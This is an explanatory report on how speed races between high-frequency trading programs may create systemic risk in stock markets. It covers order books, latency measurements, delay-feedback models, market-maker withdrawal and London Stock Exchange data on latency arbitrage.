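# Speed races between automated systems as a source of systemic risk

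## What a speed race is and when a risk is systemic

A speed race is a competition that rewards whoever acts first, so being faster than rivals matters more than absolute speed. Automated systems run such races on stock exchanges every trading day, and researchers have described similar pressures in software and weapons. People in these fields worry that competitors who keep cutting their reaction times may together create a system that breaks more easily than any of them intended.

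Suppose two trading programs, owned by different firms, learn at the same instant that a company has won a large contract. The news raises the value of the company's shares from about $10 to about $10.20, but an offer to sell 100 shares at $10.01 still stands because its owner hasn't had time to withdraw it. Both programs send an order to buy. The first order to reach the exchange gets the shares and a profit of about $19. The other arrives five millionths of a second later and gets nothing. Although both programs interpreted the news correctly and acted faster than any person could, the losing firm will tell its engineers the next morning to cut six millionths of a second from its response time.

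### Racing and merely being fast

A speed race is a competition in which arrival time determines who wins. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of what happens when people and machines interact in groups, define competition as several actors striving for a common goal that they cannot share. No fixed speed is enough in a race, because each system has to beat its quickest rival. A car's airbag controller also has to be fast, but it only has to fire the airbag before the driver's head reaches the wheel. Once it does that reliably, extra speed brings no benefit.

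Latency is the time between an event and a system's completed response to it. If both firms in the example buy new equipment that halves their latency, the same firm still wins the same $19. But neither can safely refuse to upgrade, because a firm that doesn't get faster when its rival does may never win again.

The cable that Spread Networks laid between New York and Chicago, for traders who deal in both cities, shows how unforgiving this is. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, an economics paper on the competition for speed, quotes a remark from the time that "anybody pinging both markets has to be on this line, or they're dead." Then microwave links cut the round trip to 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), then 9, then 8.5, which made the cable obsolete even though it was as fast as before.

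### When trouble spreads

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads until the whole system stops working. Most trouble doesn't spread. Suppose the losing firm hurriedly releases a program that buys when it should sell, and the firm is bankrupt by lunchtime. Its owners lose their money, but other traders take the opposite side of every bad trade, the exchange keeps matching orders, and a pension fund that wants to sell shares that afternoon gets a normal price. The loss stays private, however large it is, as long as the firm's lenders and trading partners can absorb the damage.

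If the bad trades instead made prices swing so violently that other firms' programs hit their safety limits and stopped trading, the pension fund would find almost nobody to sell to. The original mistake would be no bigger, but the failure would be systemic because the market would have stopped doing what people need it for.

Testing each program separately may not reveal this danger. Tsvetkova and colleagues stress that the collective outcomes of such systems cannot be deduced from the behaviour of the humans or the machines alone. In the example, each safety limit works exactly as its owner intended, but the trouble comes from all of them tripping together.

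The definition also depends on what a system's "job" is, and people can disagree about that. A stock market's job is to let people buy and sell at a price close to the last one. If it produces absurd prices for five minutes and then recovers, it has failed everyone who traded during that time, but an investor who only looks at closing prices may never notice. Anyone who claims that a system failed therefore has to specify what it failed to do, for whom and for how long.

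### Inside an electronic exchange

An electronic exchange keeps a list of waiting orders called the limit order book. A trader who names a price and is willing to wait submits a limit order, which joins the list. A trader who wants to deal at once submits a market order, which the exchange matches with the best orders already waiting. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) points out that a limit order may get a better price than a market order but may never be matched. The example below is an invented book for one company's shares, small enough to follow by hand.

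| Side | Price | Shares waiting | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 | Market makers |
| Sell | $10.01 | 100 | Firm B (arrived second) |
| Sell | $10.01 | 100 | Firm A (arrived first) |
| Buy | $9.99 | 200 | Market makers |
| Buy | $9.98 | 300 | Market makers |
| Buy | $9.50 | 100 | A private investor |
| Buy | $7.00 | 400 | Another private investor |

The bid is the highest price that any buyer offers, $9.99. The ask is the lowest price that any seller will accept, $10.01, and the spread is the two-cent gap between them. Suppose a market order to buy 100 shares comes in. The exchange ranks sell offers by price first, so the offers at $10.01 go ahead of the one at $10.02. Firms A and B are both asking $10.01, so the exchange fills whichever order arrived earlier. That was A's, so A makes the sale and B's order keeps waiting.

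Most large exchanges operate continuously during the trading day, processing each order the instant it arrives, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes. They don't pause to compare orders that arrive at almost the same moment, so speed helps both traders who want to take an offer before others do and traders who want to be at the front of the queue.

The market makers in the table are traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread. One that buys 100 shares at $9.99 and sells them at $10.01 makes $2. In *The race to zero*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, Haldane (2011) named two of the risks market makers take to earn the spread: the shares they hold may lose value, and the person on the other side of the trade may be better informed. He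 called the spread their insurance premium. In the contract news example, if the stale offer at $10.01 belonged to a market maker, it sold shares worth $10.20 each to a rival for $10.01, a loss the premium has to cover. Economists call what the rival did latency arbitrage.

Liquidity is a market's ability to absorb orders without a large change in price. If the pension fund sends a market order to sell 500 shares into the book above, it sells 200 at $9.99 and 300 at $9.98, and collects $4,992. The order moves the price by only a cent, so the market is liquid at this small scale.

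If the market makers cancel their orders a moment before the fund sells, only the two private investors' buy orders remain, and those may have been there for days. The fund sells 100 shares at $9.50 and 400 at $7.00, collecting $3,750. The last recorded price is 30% below the bid just before the cancellations, although nobody has learned anything bad about the company. Traders describe this as liquidity vanishing, which here means that the market makers withdrew offers they were free to withdraw.

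High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading that depends on very low latency and in which positions are held briefly; in 2011 Haldane put the longest holding period at about a day. By the late 2000s HFT firms had taken over market making on most trading venues, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. Many of the firms racing each other are therefore also the firms whose waiting orders hold the price steady, and many of them have no duty to stay in the market when conditions turn bad. Haldane acknowledged that they had made ordinary trading cheaper, but suspected that their liquidity would disappear under stress.

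### From seconds to billionths of a second

The same speech shows how quickly trading changed. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the average time to execute an order fell from around 20 seconds to around one second in the decade before 2011. By then, Haldane put the lower limit for execution on the fastest trading platforms at around 10 microseconds. HFT's share of US share trading rose from less than a fifth in 2005 to between two-thirds and three-quarters in 2011. Because 100 miles of cable might add a millisecond by his estimate, firms began paying exchanges to house their servers beside the exchange's own machines.

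The 20-second figure is an average over the orders on a single exchange, while the 10-microsecond figure is the best that the quickest platforms could do, so the drop between them isn't one continuous trend. NYSE reports a median "gateway latency" of 33 microseconds on its main market, over its faster connection protocol, for the last quarter of 2024. That figure describes the exchange's gateway, so it can't be compared directly with the one-second average for executing an order. Roytburg (2025), in *AI trading is flooding Wall Street*, reported that NYSE was processing 1.2 trillion order messages a day, three times as many as four years before.

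Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) has the best public numbers on the race itself. It gives reaction times on Eurex, the company's German derivatives exchange, for a day in February 2025. At least 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) passed between the exchange sending out a market update and an order arriving in reply. The exchange's own equipment sets that minimum. In the most active products, around ten participants had reaction times below 2,830 nanoseconds, which is within 43 nanoseconds of the minimum, or roughly the time light needs to cross 13 metres. The exchange keeps the cables to its customers' machines within 35 centimetres of each other in length, so that nobody gains an advantage from a shorter cable.

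Some firms begin to answer a message from an exchange before they have read it, because they need to be faster than their rivals, not merely fast. The opening bytes of a reply reserve a place in the exchange's network queue, so a firm can gain by transmitting as soon as the first bit of an update arrives. Its hardware reads the rest of the update while the reply is being sent, and changes the reply's destination mid-transmission if the update is not worth acting on. In July 2020 Eurex set up a dummy address for these abandoned replies because they had been putting a heavy load on the trading system.

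Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, in *Nanosecond Microstructure*, used the same exchange's timestamps to sort traders by speed. (Schlamp works for Deutsche Börse.) They took the most heavily traded futures contract on the Euro STOXX 50 share index from January to August 2025 and subtracted the fixed delay that the exchange itself imposes. What remained fell into separate bands:

- The fastest group's reaction times clustered between 0.11 and 0.12 microseconds.
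- A second group, which they label high-frequency traders, took between 3.7 and 6.0 microseconds.
- For everyone else, the middle half of reaction times lay between 107 and 218 milliseconds.

The last band is the least reliable because the method treats every order as a response to the most recent trade, even an order from a fund that is selling because it needs cash. The top band is more informative about racing. Those traders use chips that can apply a simple rule, such as a price threshold, extremely quickly, but cannot run a complex algorithm in a tenth of a microsecond.

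People are far too slow to compete in such a race. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, cite research in which a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. They add that in many areas of activity, a person needs at least about one second to notice a cue and physically respond. In 650 milliseconds, a program that reacts in 5 microseconds could react 130,000 times in succession. A person supervising a market would probably be slower than the grandmaster, who is an expert looking for one familiar pattern on one board.

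These are times for single reactions. A disturbance made up of millions of them can last for minutes or hours, long enough for someone to shut the systems down. Whether a person could have stepped in therefore depends on how long the whole disturbance lasted.

### Three questions for every case

To show that a speed race caused a systemic failure, one must establish that there was a race, that the system failed, and that the race caused the failure. It is easy to assume the third after establishing the first two.

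Participants are racing, in the sense used here, only if coming first is rewarded substantially better than coming second, so evidence of a race has to concern that difference in reward. Haste is weak evidence, because impatient managers can rush out a product even when they have no competitor. Spending purely on relative speed, such as on a cable that loses its value when a faster link opens, is much stronger evidence.

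We can judge whether a system has failed by applying the test already described for markets to whatever the system is for. A very large loss at one company doesn't count as a failure of the system if everyone else carried on as normal.

It is hard to show that a race caused a failure, because that requires a comparison with something that didn't happen, in which the same machines run at the same speed with no prize for being first. If the failure would have happened anyway, raw speed or an ordinary mistake explains it better than the race does. In the largest London shares, races over stale offers occur about once a minute per share, according to *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), and markets collapse far less often than that. Racing alone clearly isn't enough to bring a market down, though it could still make a collapse more likely or deeper. Racing could also do its harm years before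 a collapse, by making slower traders unprofitable or giving a firm a reason to drop a safety test, and records from the day of the collapse might then show no race.

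## General arguments that speed can make a system unstable

People who worry about speed races have suggested many ways in which racing could make a system easier to break. Most of them are versions of four claims:

- Feedback delay is the time between a change in a system and the moment a correction to it takes effect. Participants who react strongly to old information can push the system past the point they were aiming for.
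- Crowding means that many systems follow the same few strategies, so that they act together. A race may cause it by leaving only a few strategies fast enough to win.
- Withdrawal means that participants who normally absorb shocks stop or leave when conditions worsen. A race may drive out the ones who would have stayed.
- Dropped checks are safety tests that someone removed or shortened because they cost time in a race.

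Feedback delay, crowding, withdrawal and dropped checks should each leave different traces. Feedback delay produces swings back and forth, and crowding produces many firms sending the same kind of order at once. When firms withdraw, the order book is left nearly empty. A dropped check leaves a fault that an ordinary test would have caught, and ideally a record that someone decided to skip the test to save time.

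### Strong reactions to old information

Suppose a share price has been sitting $1 above the value that traders think is right. They start selling, and the bigger the gap they see, the faster their selling pushes the price down. But the prices on their screens are one second old. The simplest equation for this is

x′(t) = −g · x(t − τ)

Here x is the gap between the price and the right value, and x′ is the speed at which the gap changes. τ is the delay, and g is how strongly the traders react. If g is 1 per second, traders who see a gap of $1 push the price down at $1 a second.

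With g at 1 per second and a delay of one second, the gap closes after the first second. The traders keep selling for another second because their screens still show earlier prices, which were too high, and the price ends up 50 cents too low. Then they buy for too long, and the price ends up 24 cents too high. The swings keep shrinking until they die out.

If the traders react twice as strongly, they close the gap in half a second. But they still sell for a full second after that, and the price falls to $1.50 below the right value. It then overshoots by $2.08 on the way back, and each swing is bigger than the one before.

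The deviation dies out only if g times τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes the full range of behaviour when g is 1. Up to a delay of about 0.37 the deviation shrinks smoothly, between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots but settles, and above 1.57 the swings grow without limit. The same thresholds apply to g times τ for other values of g, because measuring time in units of 1/g turns every case into this one.

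| Reaction g (per second) | Delay τ (seconds) | g × τ | What happens to a $1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | Closes without overshooting |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Swings to −$0.50, then +$0.24, and settles |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Swings to −$1.50, then +$2.08, and keeps growing |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Swings to −$0.50, then +$0.24, and settles twice as fast |

The limit of π/2 comes from the borderline case, in which the gap swings forever without growing or shrinking. If the gap is x = cos(ωt), where ω sets how quickly the swing repeats, the left side of the equation is −ω sin(ωt) and the right side is −g cos(ωt − ωτ). Since cos(θ − π/2) = sin θ, the two sides match when ωτ = π/2 and ω = g, which gives gτ = π/2. The correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so the traders push hardest when the price is exactly right.

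In real markets, new shocks keep hitting prices before earlier gaps have closed. Hunt, Korniss and Szymanski (2010), in *Network Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays*, added random shocks to the same equation. They found that, for any given delay, the average size of the fluctuations was smallest when gτ was about 0.73. Stronger reactions made the fluctuations larger, well before the system reached the limit of stability.

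They also simulated a network of 100 units, each adjusting to match its neighbours, with a delay 20% over the limit. When every unit corrected itself at every step, the differences between them kept growing. When the units corrected less often, the network settled down. Units that never corrected still drifted apart, but more slowly than those that corrected at every step. *Analytic treatment of the network synchronization problem with time delays* (2010) later explained mathematically why less correction can help when delays are long.

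The same reasoning applies to crowding, because g describes the combined reaction of everyone in the market. If ten traders each see prices one second late and react with a g of 0.2 per second, any one of them alone would close the gap smoothly, so each firm could test its program by itself and find nothing wrong. But if all ten respond to the same gap in the same way, their combined g is 2 and the swings grow.

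A race could encourage such crowding because the fastest chips on Eurex can apply only simple rules, and the number of simple rules is limited. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues use this kind of crowding to explain sub-second price jumps. But traders at any speed can also crowd into one strategy because it is profitable or fashionable.

Racing can lower gτ or raise it. A firm that cuts its latency shortens a delay, and if every delay in the market shrank while reactions stayed equally strong, the market would become more stable. The danger comes when firms act faster but their information still arrives late. *Network Coordination and Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays* (2012) distinguishes the time information takes to travel from the time participants take to decide and act. A firm that buys a faster chip shortens only its decision and action time. If it still relies on price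 reports that arrive a second late, and uses the chip to send more orders per second, then g rises while most of τ stays the same.

Slow supervision creates the same mismatch. Haldane mentions an American trading firm that went bust in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee accidentally turned on an algorithm. The company took 47 minutes to notice, about 176 times as long as it took to fail. Running the algorithm at half speed would have given supervisors only another 16 seconds. An alarm that worked in less than 16 seconds would have let them react sooner without slowing trading.

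The equation is a very simple model with one gap, one fixed delay, and traders who never change strategy or run out of money. It proves that delayed corrections can cause instability, but determining whether they did so in a real market requires data on who saw what and when.

Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, presents a small sample of such data. He wrote the paper after American regulators let an exchange deliberately delay messages by 350 microseconds, and he complained that nobody knew how such a delay would affect the market as a whole. His example is half a second of trading in Suncor, a Canadian oil company, on an otherwise ordinary day. Suncor shares traded on several exchanges, and reports of their prices reached the wider market late, in three distinct bunches. The slope of the price changed a few milliseconds after the first bunch. After similar delays, the price made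 a large jump following the second bunch and collapsed following the third.

Johnson argues that some trading programs could see only the slower reports and, when many arrived at once, mistook old trades for a sudden burst of activity and rushed to join in. That would be an example of fast actors misled by slow information, but he shows only an association in a single case. He doesn't identify the programs or show that they traded on the late reports. Heavy trading might also have both delayed the reports and moved the price, in which case the late reports didn't cause the price move. And without a count of the times when reports bunched up and nothing happened, it is hard to judge how surprising the association is.

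Bunching of the delays does matter in principle. According to *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009), a feedback loop whose delays are spread around an average is stable whenever the same loop with a single fixed delay of that average would be. In that equation, then, spreading the delays does no harm, and it may help. Johnson warns that regulators can't count on delays being independent in a fast market.

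### Market makers who leave

Haldane made the best-known argument about withdrawal in *The race to zero*. A market maker that can change its quotes within microseconds takes less risk, so it can offer a narrower spread, which attracts customers. Slower market makers can't match its prices and lose business, so they must either get faster or withdraw.

Fast firms make trading cheaper on a normal day. In a crisis, prices swing more widely and holding shares becomes riskier, so these firms widen their spreads or stop quoting altogether. Slower, more patient traders ought to step in and buy at this point, but many of the slower market makers have already left the business, and those that remain may be afraid to trade on prices that are seconds out of date. Haldane calls this a "double liquidity void" because neither the usual market makers nor their backup is trading.

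He adds that the trouble is unlikely to stay in one share. Fast firms make money by removing price differences between exchanges, and between shares and the futures based on them, so a false price in one place quickly spreads to the others.

A firm that slowed down on its own would lose its customers to faster rivals, and the market would be no safer. Haldane compares the situation to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal.

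The first step of this argument has decent evidence behind it. In a 2010 study of 26 NASDAQ shares, which Haldane cites, Brogaard estimated that HFT reduced the price impact of a 1,000-share trade by about 8 cents. Haldane found that volatility-adjusted spreads for the 20 largest British companies fell by about 90% between 2004 and 2011. He was uneasy about that adjustment, however. Dividing by volatility makes spreads look smaller on volatile days, when it is most important to know how they changed.

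Haldane looked for signs of growing danger by comparing American shares in the S&P 500 index in two periods. From 2005 to 2010, volatility was about 10 percentage points higher than from 1990 to 2004, and the correlation between shares was about 8 points higher. Shares also moved together more strongly for any given rise in volatility. HFT was growing during the later period, but that period also included the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. When investors fear that the banking system is collapsing, they sell almost everything, which raises both volatility and correlation however fast they trade. Haldane also used one-year measures, so the panic of late 2008 stayed in his figures well into 2009.

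He acknowledged that coincidence doesn't prove causation. In the most useful comparison he cites, volatility within the day had risen most in markets that were open to HFT. This at least compares markets with more and less HFT during the same crisis, though fast traders may prefer volatile markets in the first place.

Haldane's other main evidence comes from Smith (2010), *Is high-frequency trading inducing changes in market microstructure and dynamics?*, and concerns the Hurst coefficient of share price returns. A coefficient of 0.5 fits a random walk, in which the next step doesn't depend on earlier ones. A coefficient above 0.5 means persistence, so that a large return makes another large return more likely. Haldane reported that the coefficient had been rising above 0.5 since about 2005, and took this as a sign of "fat-tailed persistence".

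Smith measured the dollar value of shares traded each second in 14 heavily traded American companies from January 2002 to May 2009. For the companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the coefficient had barely passed 0.55 by late 2005, then rose above 0.6 within a couple of years, which means that busy seconds had become more likely to follow other busy seconds. Smith did not investigate whether prices and returns behaved the same way, which he called a crucial open issue.

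Persistence in trading may still have spread to prices, but one can't assume it did. *There's more to volatility than volume* reports that trading volume and the frequency of trades rise and fall with volatility, but finds other influences more important in the data it examines. Smith's result isn't clear evidence of racing either. The persistence came from trades of less than about 1,500 shares, and he suggests that firms may create it by splitting large orders into small pieces. A pension fund, for example, could split its orders this way without racing other traders.

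Another problem is that a rise in the Hurst coefficient doesn't by itself show that extreme events have become more common. The coefficient measures persistence, which is present when the order of the values in a series matters. A series has fat tails if extreme values turn up more often than they would under a bell curve, whatever their order. When Smith randomly shuffled the seconds of each trading day, the coefficient dropped to about 0.5, even though every extreme value was still in the data and the tails were just as fat.

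Haldane used the coefficient to explain why fast market makers would widen their spreads in a crisis. His equation (1) gives the range over which a price may move during a period of length T:

R(T) = κ · σ_T · T^H

In this equation, κ is a constant, σ_T is the standard deviation (the usual measure of volatility) and H is the Hurst coefficient. For a firm that holds shares only briefly, Haldane sets T to 1 and concludes that a higher H magnifies the range of prices the firm must worry about. But at T = 1, H has no effect, because 1 raised to any power is 1, and the range is just κ times the volatility. If T is below 1, a higher H makes the range smaller. Haldane also notes in a footnote that the equation holds only when T is large, so he can't use it to say much about short holding periods.

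The equation supports Haldane's argument better for slow traders. At T = 50, raising H from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the range by nearly five. If prices were that persistent, people who hold shares for longer would face much more risk, and Haldane could use this to explain why slow market makers struggle to compete. However, Smith didn't measure how persistent prices are.

Most of the withdrawal argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on the Hurst coefficient. Volatility rises in a crash, which makes holding shares riskier and gives market makers that are free to leave a reason to do so. Haldane points to the Flash Crash, in which many HFT firms cut back the liquidity they offered. The argument is weaker where it claims that slower firms would have saved the market if the race hadn't removed them. Smith recalls that during the 1987 crash many NASDAQ market makers, who dealt by telephone,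 didn't pick up the phone, so slow human traders withdrew too. Blaming a race for a liquidity void therefore requires showing that it removed traders who would have stayed in the market.

### Systems without slack

Haldane ended his account of contagion with the sociologist Charles Perrow's earlier argument, in *Normal Accidents*, that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls a system complex when its parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. A system is tightly coupled when there is little slack between steps, so a fault in one place quickly forces a change elsewhere.

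Trains that run three minutes apart are tightly coupled, so one stalled train stops the line. If they ran an hour apart, a ten-minute delay to one of them would hardly matter. But even a tightly coupled railway is fairly simple, and the controller knows which train is stuck and what to do. Perrow was concerned with systems in which small faults combine in ways that operators don't understand, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from how the system is built, even though they may be rare.

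Racing fits the coupling half of this theory very well, because competitors cut slack, the pauses in which a system could wait, compare or ask somebody. It fits the complexity half less well. Haldane says that trading had become more complex as well as more tightly coupled, but he attributes much of the complexity to regulators, who wanted exchanges to compete. Trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange spread across many platforms, and the exchange's own share of that trading fell from about 80% in 2005 to 24% in early 2011. A market with that many platforms would still be complicated if it were slower.

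Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because there is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, and almost any large system looks complex and tightly coupled after an accident. It is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for proving what caused an accident. In particular, it can help investigators look for slack that someone removed from the system.

Safety checks are this kind of slack. If one of the fastest firms on Eurex added a 100-nanosecond test, such as a check for absurdly large orders, it would fall out of the leading group. A firm that skips the test keeps the whole reward for being fast, while other people bear part of the losses if a bad order disrupts the market. The same reasoning applies before a firm releases a program, when a week of testing may give a rival a week's lead.

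A firm in a speed race still has good reasons to keep the checks that protect it from bankruptcy, and it can sometimes run a check without losing any time. The checks most at risk from racing are those that mainly protect others. A missing check is not enough to show that racing was to blame, because people also forget checks or never think of them.

*Predicting the Behavior of Techno-Social Systems* (Vespignani, 2009) takes a broader view of how problems spread. It describes techno-social systems as large physical infrastructures, such as power grids and transport networks, embedded in a web of communication and computing driven by human behaviour. An electronic stock market, with its cables, matching engines, programs and investors, fits this description well.

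He says the difficulty is that these systems work on several scales of time and distance at once, and events on each scale help shape events on the others. In the fourteenth century, the plague spread across Europe from each place to the places next to it. A modern epidemic can cross an ocean by plane while also spreading through a city on commuter trains, so anyone who studies only the commuters will miss where the next outbreak comes from. A stock market similarly has programs reacting in microseconds, traders in seconds and fund managers over days, all affecting the same prices.

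People, unlike storms, also change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. Vespignani warns that data from normal times may be a poor guide to a catastrophe, because people under stress take the system into "unknown territory". Even a long record of narrow spreads in calm markets could similarly mislead about how a market will behave in a crisis.

Vespignani is mainly concerned with how the parts of such systems are connected and how little data exist on people's behaviour in emergencies. He doesn't argue that speed makes the systems fragile, and he describes a case in which acting quickly helps. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. The physicist Motter, whose work he cites, proposed deliberately switching off selected parts of the network early to keep the damage from spreading. This works only if someone or something acts before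 the cascade ends.

### When faster is safer

The strongest reply to all four claims is that quick reactions also stop small problems from becoming large ones. In the delay equation with random shocks, Hunt and colleagues found that without a delay, stronger correction always helps, and doubling g halves the fluctuations (measured as the average squared gap). With a delay, halving τ while keeping gτ the same also halves them. The equation therefore supports faster reactions, since the surest way to calm an unstable loop is to shorten the delay.

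Evidence from markets partly supports this reply. If a share trades at $10 on one exchange and $10.20 on another, a trader who buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one pulls the two prices together. The faster this happens, the fewer people trade at a wrong price. In their review, Tsvetkova and colleagues cite experiments in which trading algorithms made markets more efficient. In some of these, the presence of algorithms led human traders to behave more rationally, and price bubbles shrank. The researchers also attribute price spikes and crashes to algorithms. They suggest that the net effect depends on how common the algorithms are, how fast they decide and how good their information is, and on the experience and expectations of the human traders.

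Slowing part of a system can also make it less stable. A rule that delayed price reports but let traders send orders as fast as before would increase τ and leave g unchanged, which in the equation moves the system closer to the point where swings grow.

The reply is convincing for a system in which every important delay shrinks together, but a race rewards competitors for shortening only some delays. A trading firm that cuts five microseconds from its own latency may win trades worth millions, whereas improving the public price feed would help its rivals as much as itself. A more alert supervisor would not help the firm reach a stale quote before a competitor either. A race therefore tends to shorten the delays that give a competitive advantage and leave the others unchanged, unless an exchange or a regulator makes somebody shorten those too.

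## The trading race on the London Stock Exchange

The most detailed measurements of a speed race come from the London Stock Exchange. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) counts how often trading firms there compete over the same out-of-date quote, a practice known as latency arbitrage, which traders also call sniping.

### Why equal traders still race

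In the contract news example, one firm was slightly faster than the other. Suppose instead that both have identical machines and their orders reach the exchange at the same instant. The exchange processes the messages for each share one at a time, so one firm still gets the shares and the other gets nothing.

Older theories of trading assume that people profit from information because others don't have it, as when someone who hears early about a takeover buys from people who haven't heard. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, argues that a continuous exchange also creates profits from news that everyone receives and understands at once.

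The news is often a price change in another market. If S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago, funds that track the index should jump too, and anyone still offering them at the old price is selling too cheaply. Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues where American shares trade, so a price change on one can make quotes on all the others out of date.

### Five firms and one stale quote

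Budish, Cramton and Shim built a model of this race. In a simplified version, five equally fast firms trade a share that everybody agrees is worth $10.00. One firm acts as market maker, offering to buy 100 shares at $9.99 and to sell 100 at $10.01, while the other four wait. Each investor trades 100 shares and pays the market maker half the spread, or one cent a share. Each piece of public news moves the value of the share by 10 cents. Nine investors trade for each piece of news.

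When good news raises the value to $10.10, the market maker tries to cancel its offer at $10.01, and the other four firms try to buy. All five messages arrive together, and the exchange handles them in random order. With N firms, the cancellation comes first with probability 1/N, here one time in five. Otherwise a rival buys the shares for 9 cents each below their value, and the market maker loses $9.

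| Firm | From nine investors | From one piece of news, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker | +$9.00 | −$7.20 (loses $9 four times in five) | $1.80 |
| Each of the four rivals | $0 | +$1.80 (gains $9 one time in five) | $1.80 |

It is no accident that all five firms earn the same. A market maker that charged only enough to cover its expected loss would set a half-spread of about 0.8 cents. It would then earn nothing, while each rival earned about $1.84, so it would do better to stop quoting and join them. It therefore widens the spread until quoting pays as well as sniping:

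λ_i · h − λ_n · ((N − 1)/N) · (J − h) = λ_n · (1/N) · (J − h)

Here h is the half-spread, J is the size of the price jump, and λ_i and λ_n are how often investors and news arrive. The left side is the market maker's profit per share and the right side is a rival's. Moving the loss to the right gives

λ_i · h = λ_n · (J − h)

With nine investors per piece of news and a 10-cent jump, 9h = 10 − h, so h is one cent.

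The total investors pay does not depend on N, the number of firms. With ten firms instead of five, each firm would earn 90 cents instead of $1.80, but investors would still pay $9 in total. They would also pay $9 if every firm had faster machines. But if only one firm bought a faster machine, it would win every race and collect the whole $9. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to invest in speed although all of them would be better off if none did. If firms keep joining until racing is no longer profitable, they spend the entire $9 on speed.

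Aquilina and colleagues extend the model to include slow market makers. A slow firm never cancels in time, so it loses the full $9 on each piece of news, but it also earns $9 from investors. It breaks even at the same spread that the fast firms would charge. No fast firm then needs to quote, and all five can snipe and still earn $1.80 each.

### Spending on speed

Firms have spent heavily to win. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) puts the cost of the 2010 cable between New York and Chicago at $300 million. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that one of the trades it served, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index, was worth about $75 million a year. A firm that won every race for that trade would have needed about four years to earn back the cost of the cable.

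Besides the microwave links that made the cable obsolete, firms have paid for undersea cables, chips with the trading rules built into the hardware, the exchanges' own data feeds, and space for their servers in the exchange's building (co-location). Aquilina and colleagues also mention property beside exchanges and on their rooftops, and a 2021 report of dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia. Around 2015, the head of an American trading firm told one of these researchers that seven firms were on the "lead lap" in the United States.

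### How to see the losers

Neither spending figures nor ordinary market data show how often firms race or how much other traders lose. Market data list only completed trades and orders that join the book, so they include the winner of a race but omit the firms that lost it.

A sniper usually sends an "immediate-or-cancel" order, which tells the exchange to execute the trade at once or cancel it. The exchange sends back a failure message if the order arrives too late, or if a market maker tries to cancel a quote that someone has already taken. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where Aquilina and O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain all these messages for every company in the FTSE 350 index. Excluding one day of corrupted data, the dataset contains 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015.

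A single clock stamped each message as it reached the outer wall of the exchange's network, the last point at which a firm's own speed matters. The researchers counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one of them tried to take the quote. The others could be trying to take it or to cancel it.
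- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second message arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first.

The last condition needs a time cut-off. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the quickest traders needed another 29 microseconds to respond. A message that arrived within that combined time after another could not be a response to it, and was presumably a response to the same news. The cut-off varied with the exchange's own delay and averaged about 200 microseconds, with a maximum of 500.

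The researchers found 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 share, far more than coincidence can explain. If messages arrived at random, two that could belong to a race would land within 500 microseconds of each other, on the same side of the order book, about 3.6 times a day.

### Five hundred races a day

Those 537 races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds, and about 22% of the day's trading volume in FTSE 100 shares changed hands during them. The other 250 companies in the FTSE 350 averaged only 70 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, although the average margin was 79 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange's outer wall slightly later than a losing one but passed through the exchange's internal systems more quickly.

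The average race was worth only about £2, or roughly half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later, which suggests that some of the signals firms race on are unreliable.

Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins in races and more than 80% of the losses, as one would expect if only a few firms are fast enough to compete and luck decides between them. These six did about 80% of the taking in races but posted only 42% of the quotes that were taken, while other participants posted the remaining 58%. Four of the six were especially one-sided, doing 57% of the taking and posting 11% of the quotes.

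The races look more like the version of the model with slow market makers than the version in which a fast firm quotes. Snipers won about 90% of races, and market makers that cancelled in time won the rest. Firms outside the top six tried to cancel in fewer than 8% of the races in which their quotes were at stake. The researchers' best guess is that by the time these firms realised a quote was stale, they had already received notice that somebody had taken it.

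*The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), in which the American economics research organisation NBER summarises the study, reports that the top firms remove more liquidity from the market than they provide. The study measured this only within races, so a firm that snipes for a few hundredths of a second could still be a net provider of liquidity for the rest of the day.

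### A small tax on a great many trades

A market maker in London could expect to lose money on any quote that traders took in a race. Ten seconds after such a trade, it had lost about 1.8 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded, whereas it made about 0.2 on other trades. Even the top six firms lost 1.7 basis points when their own quotes were stale.

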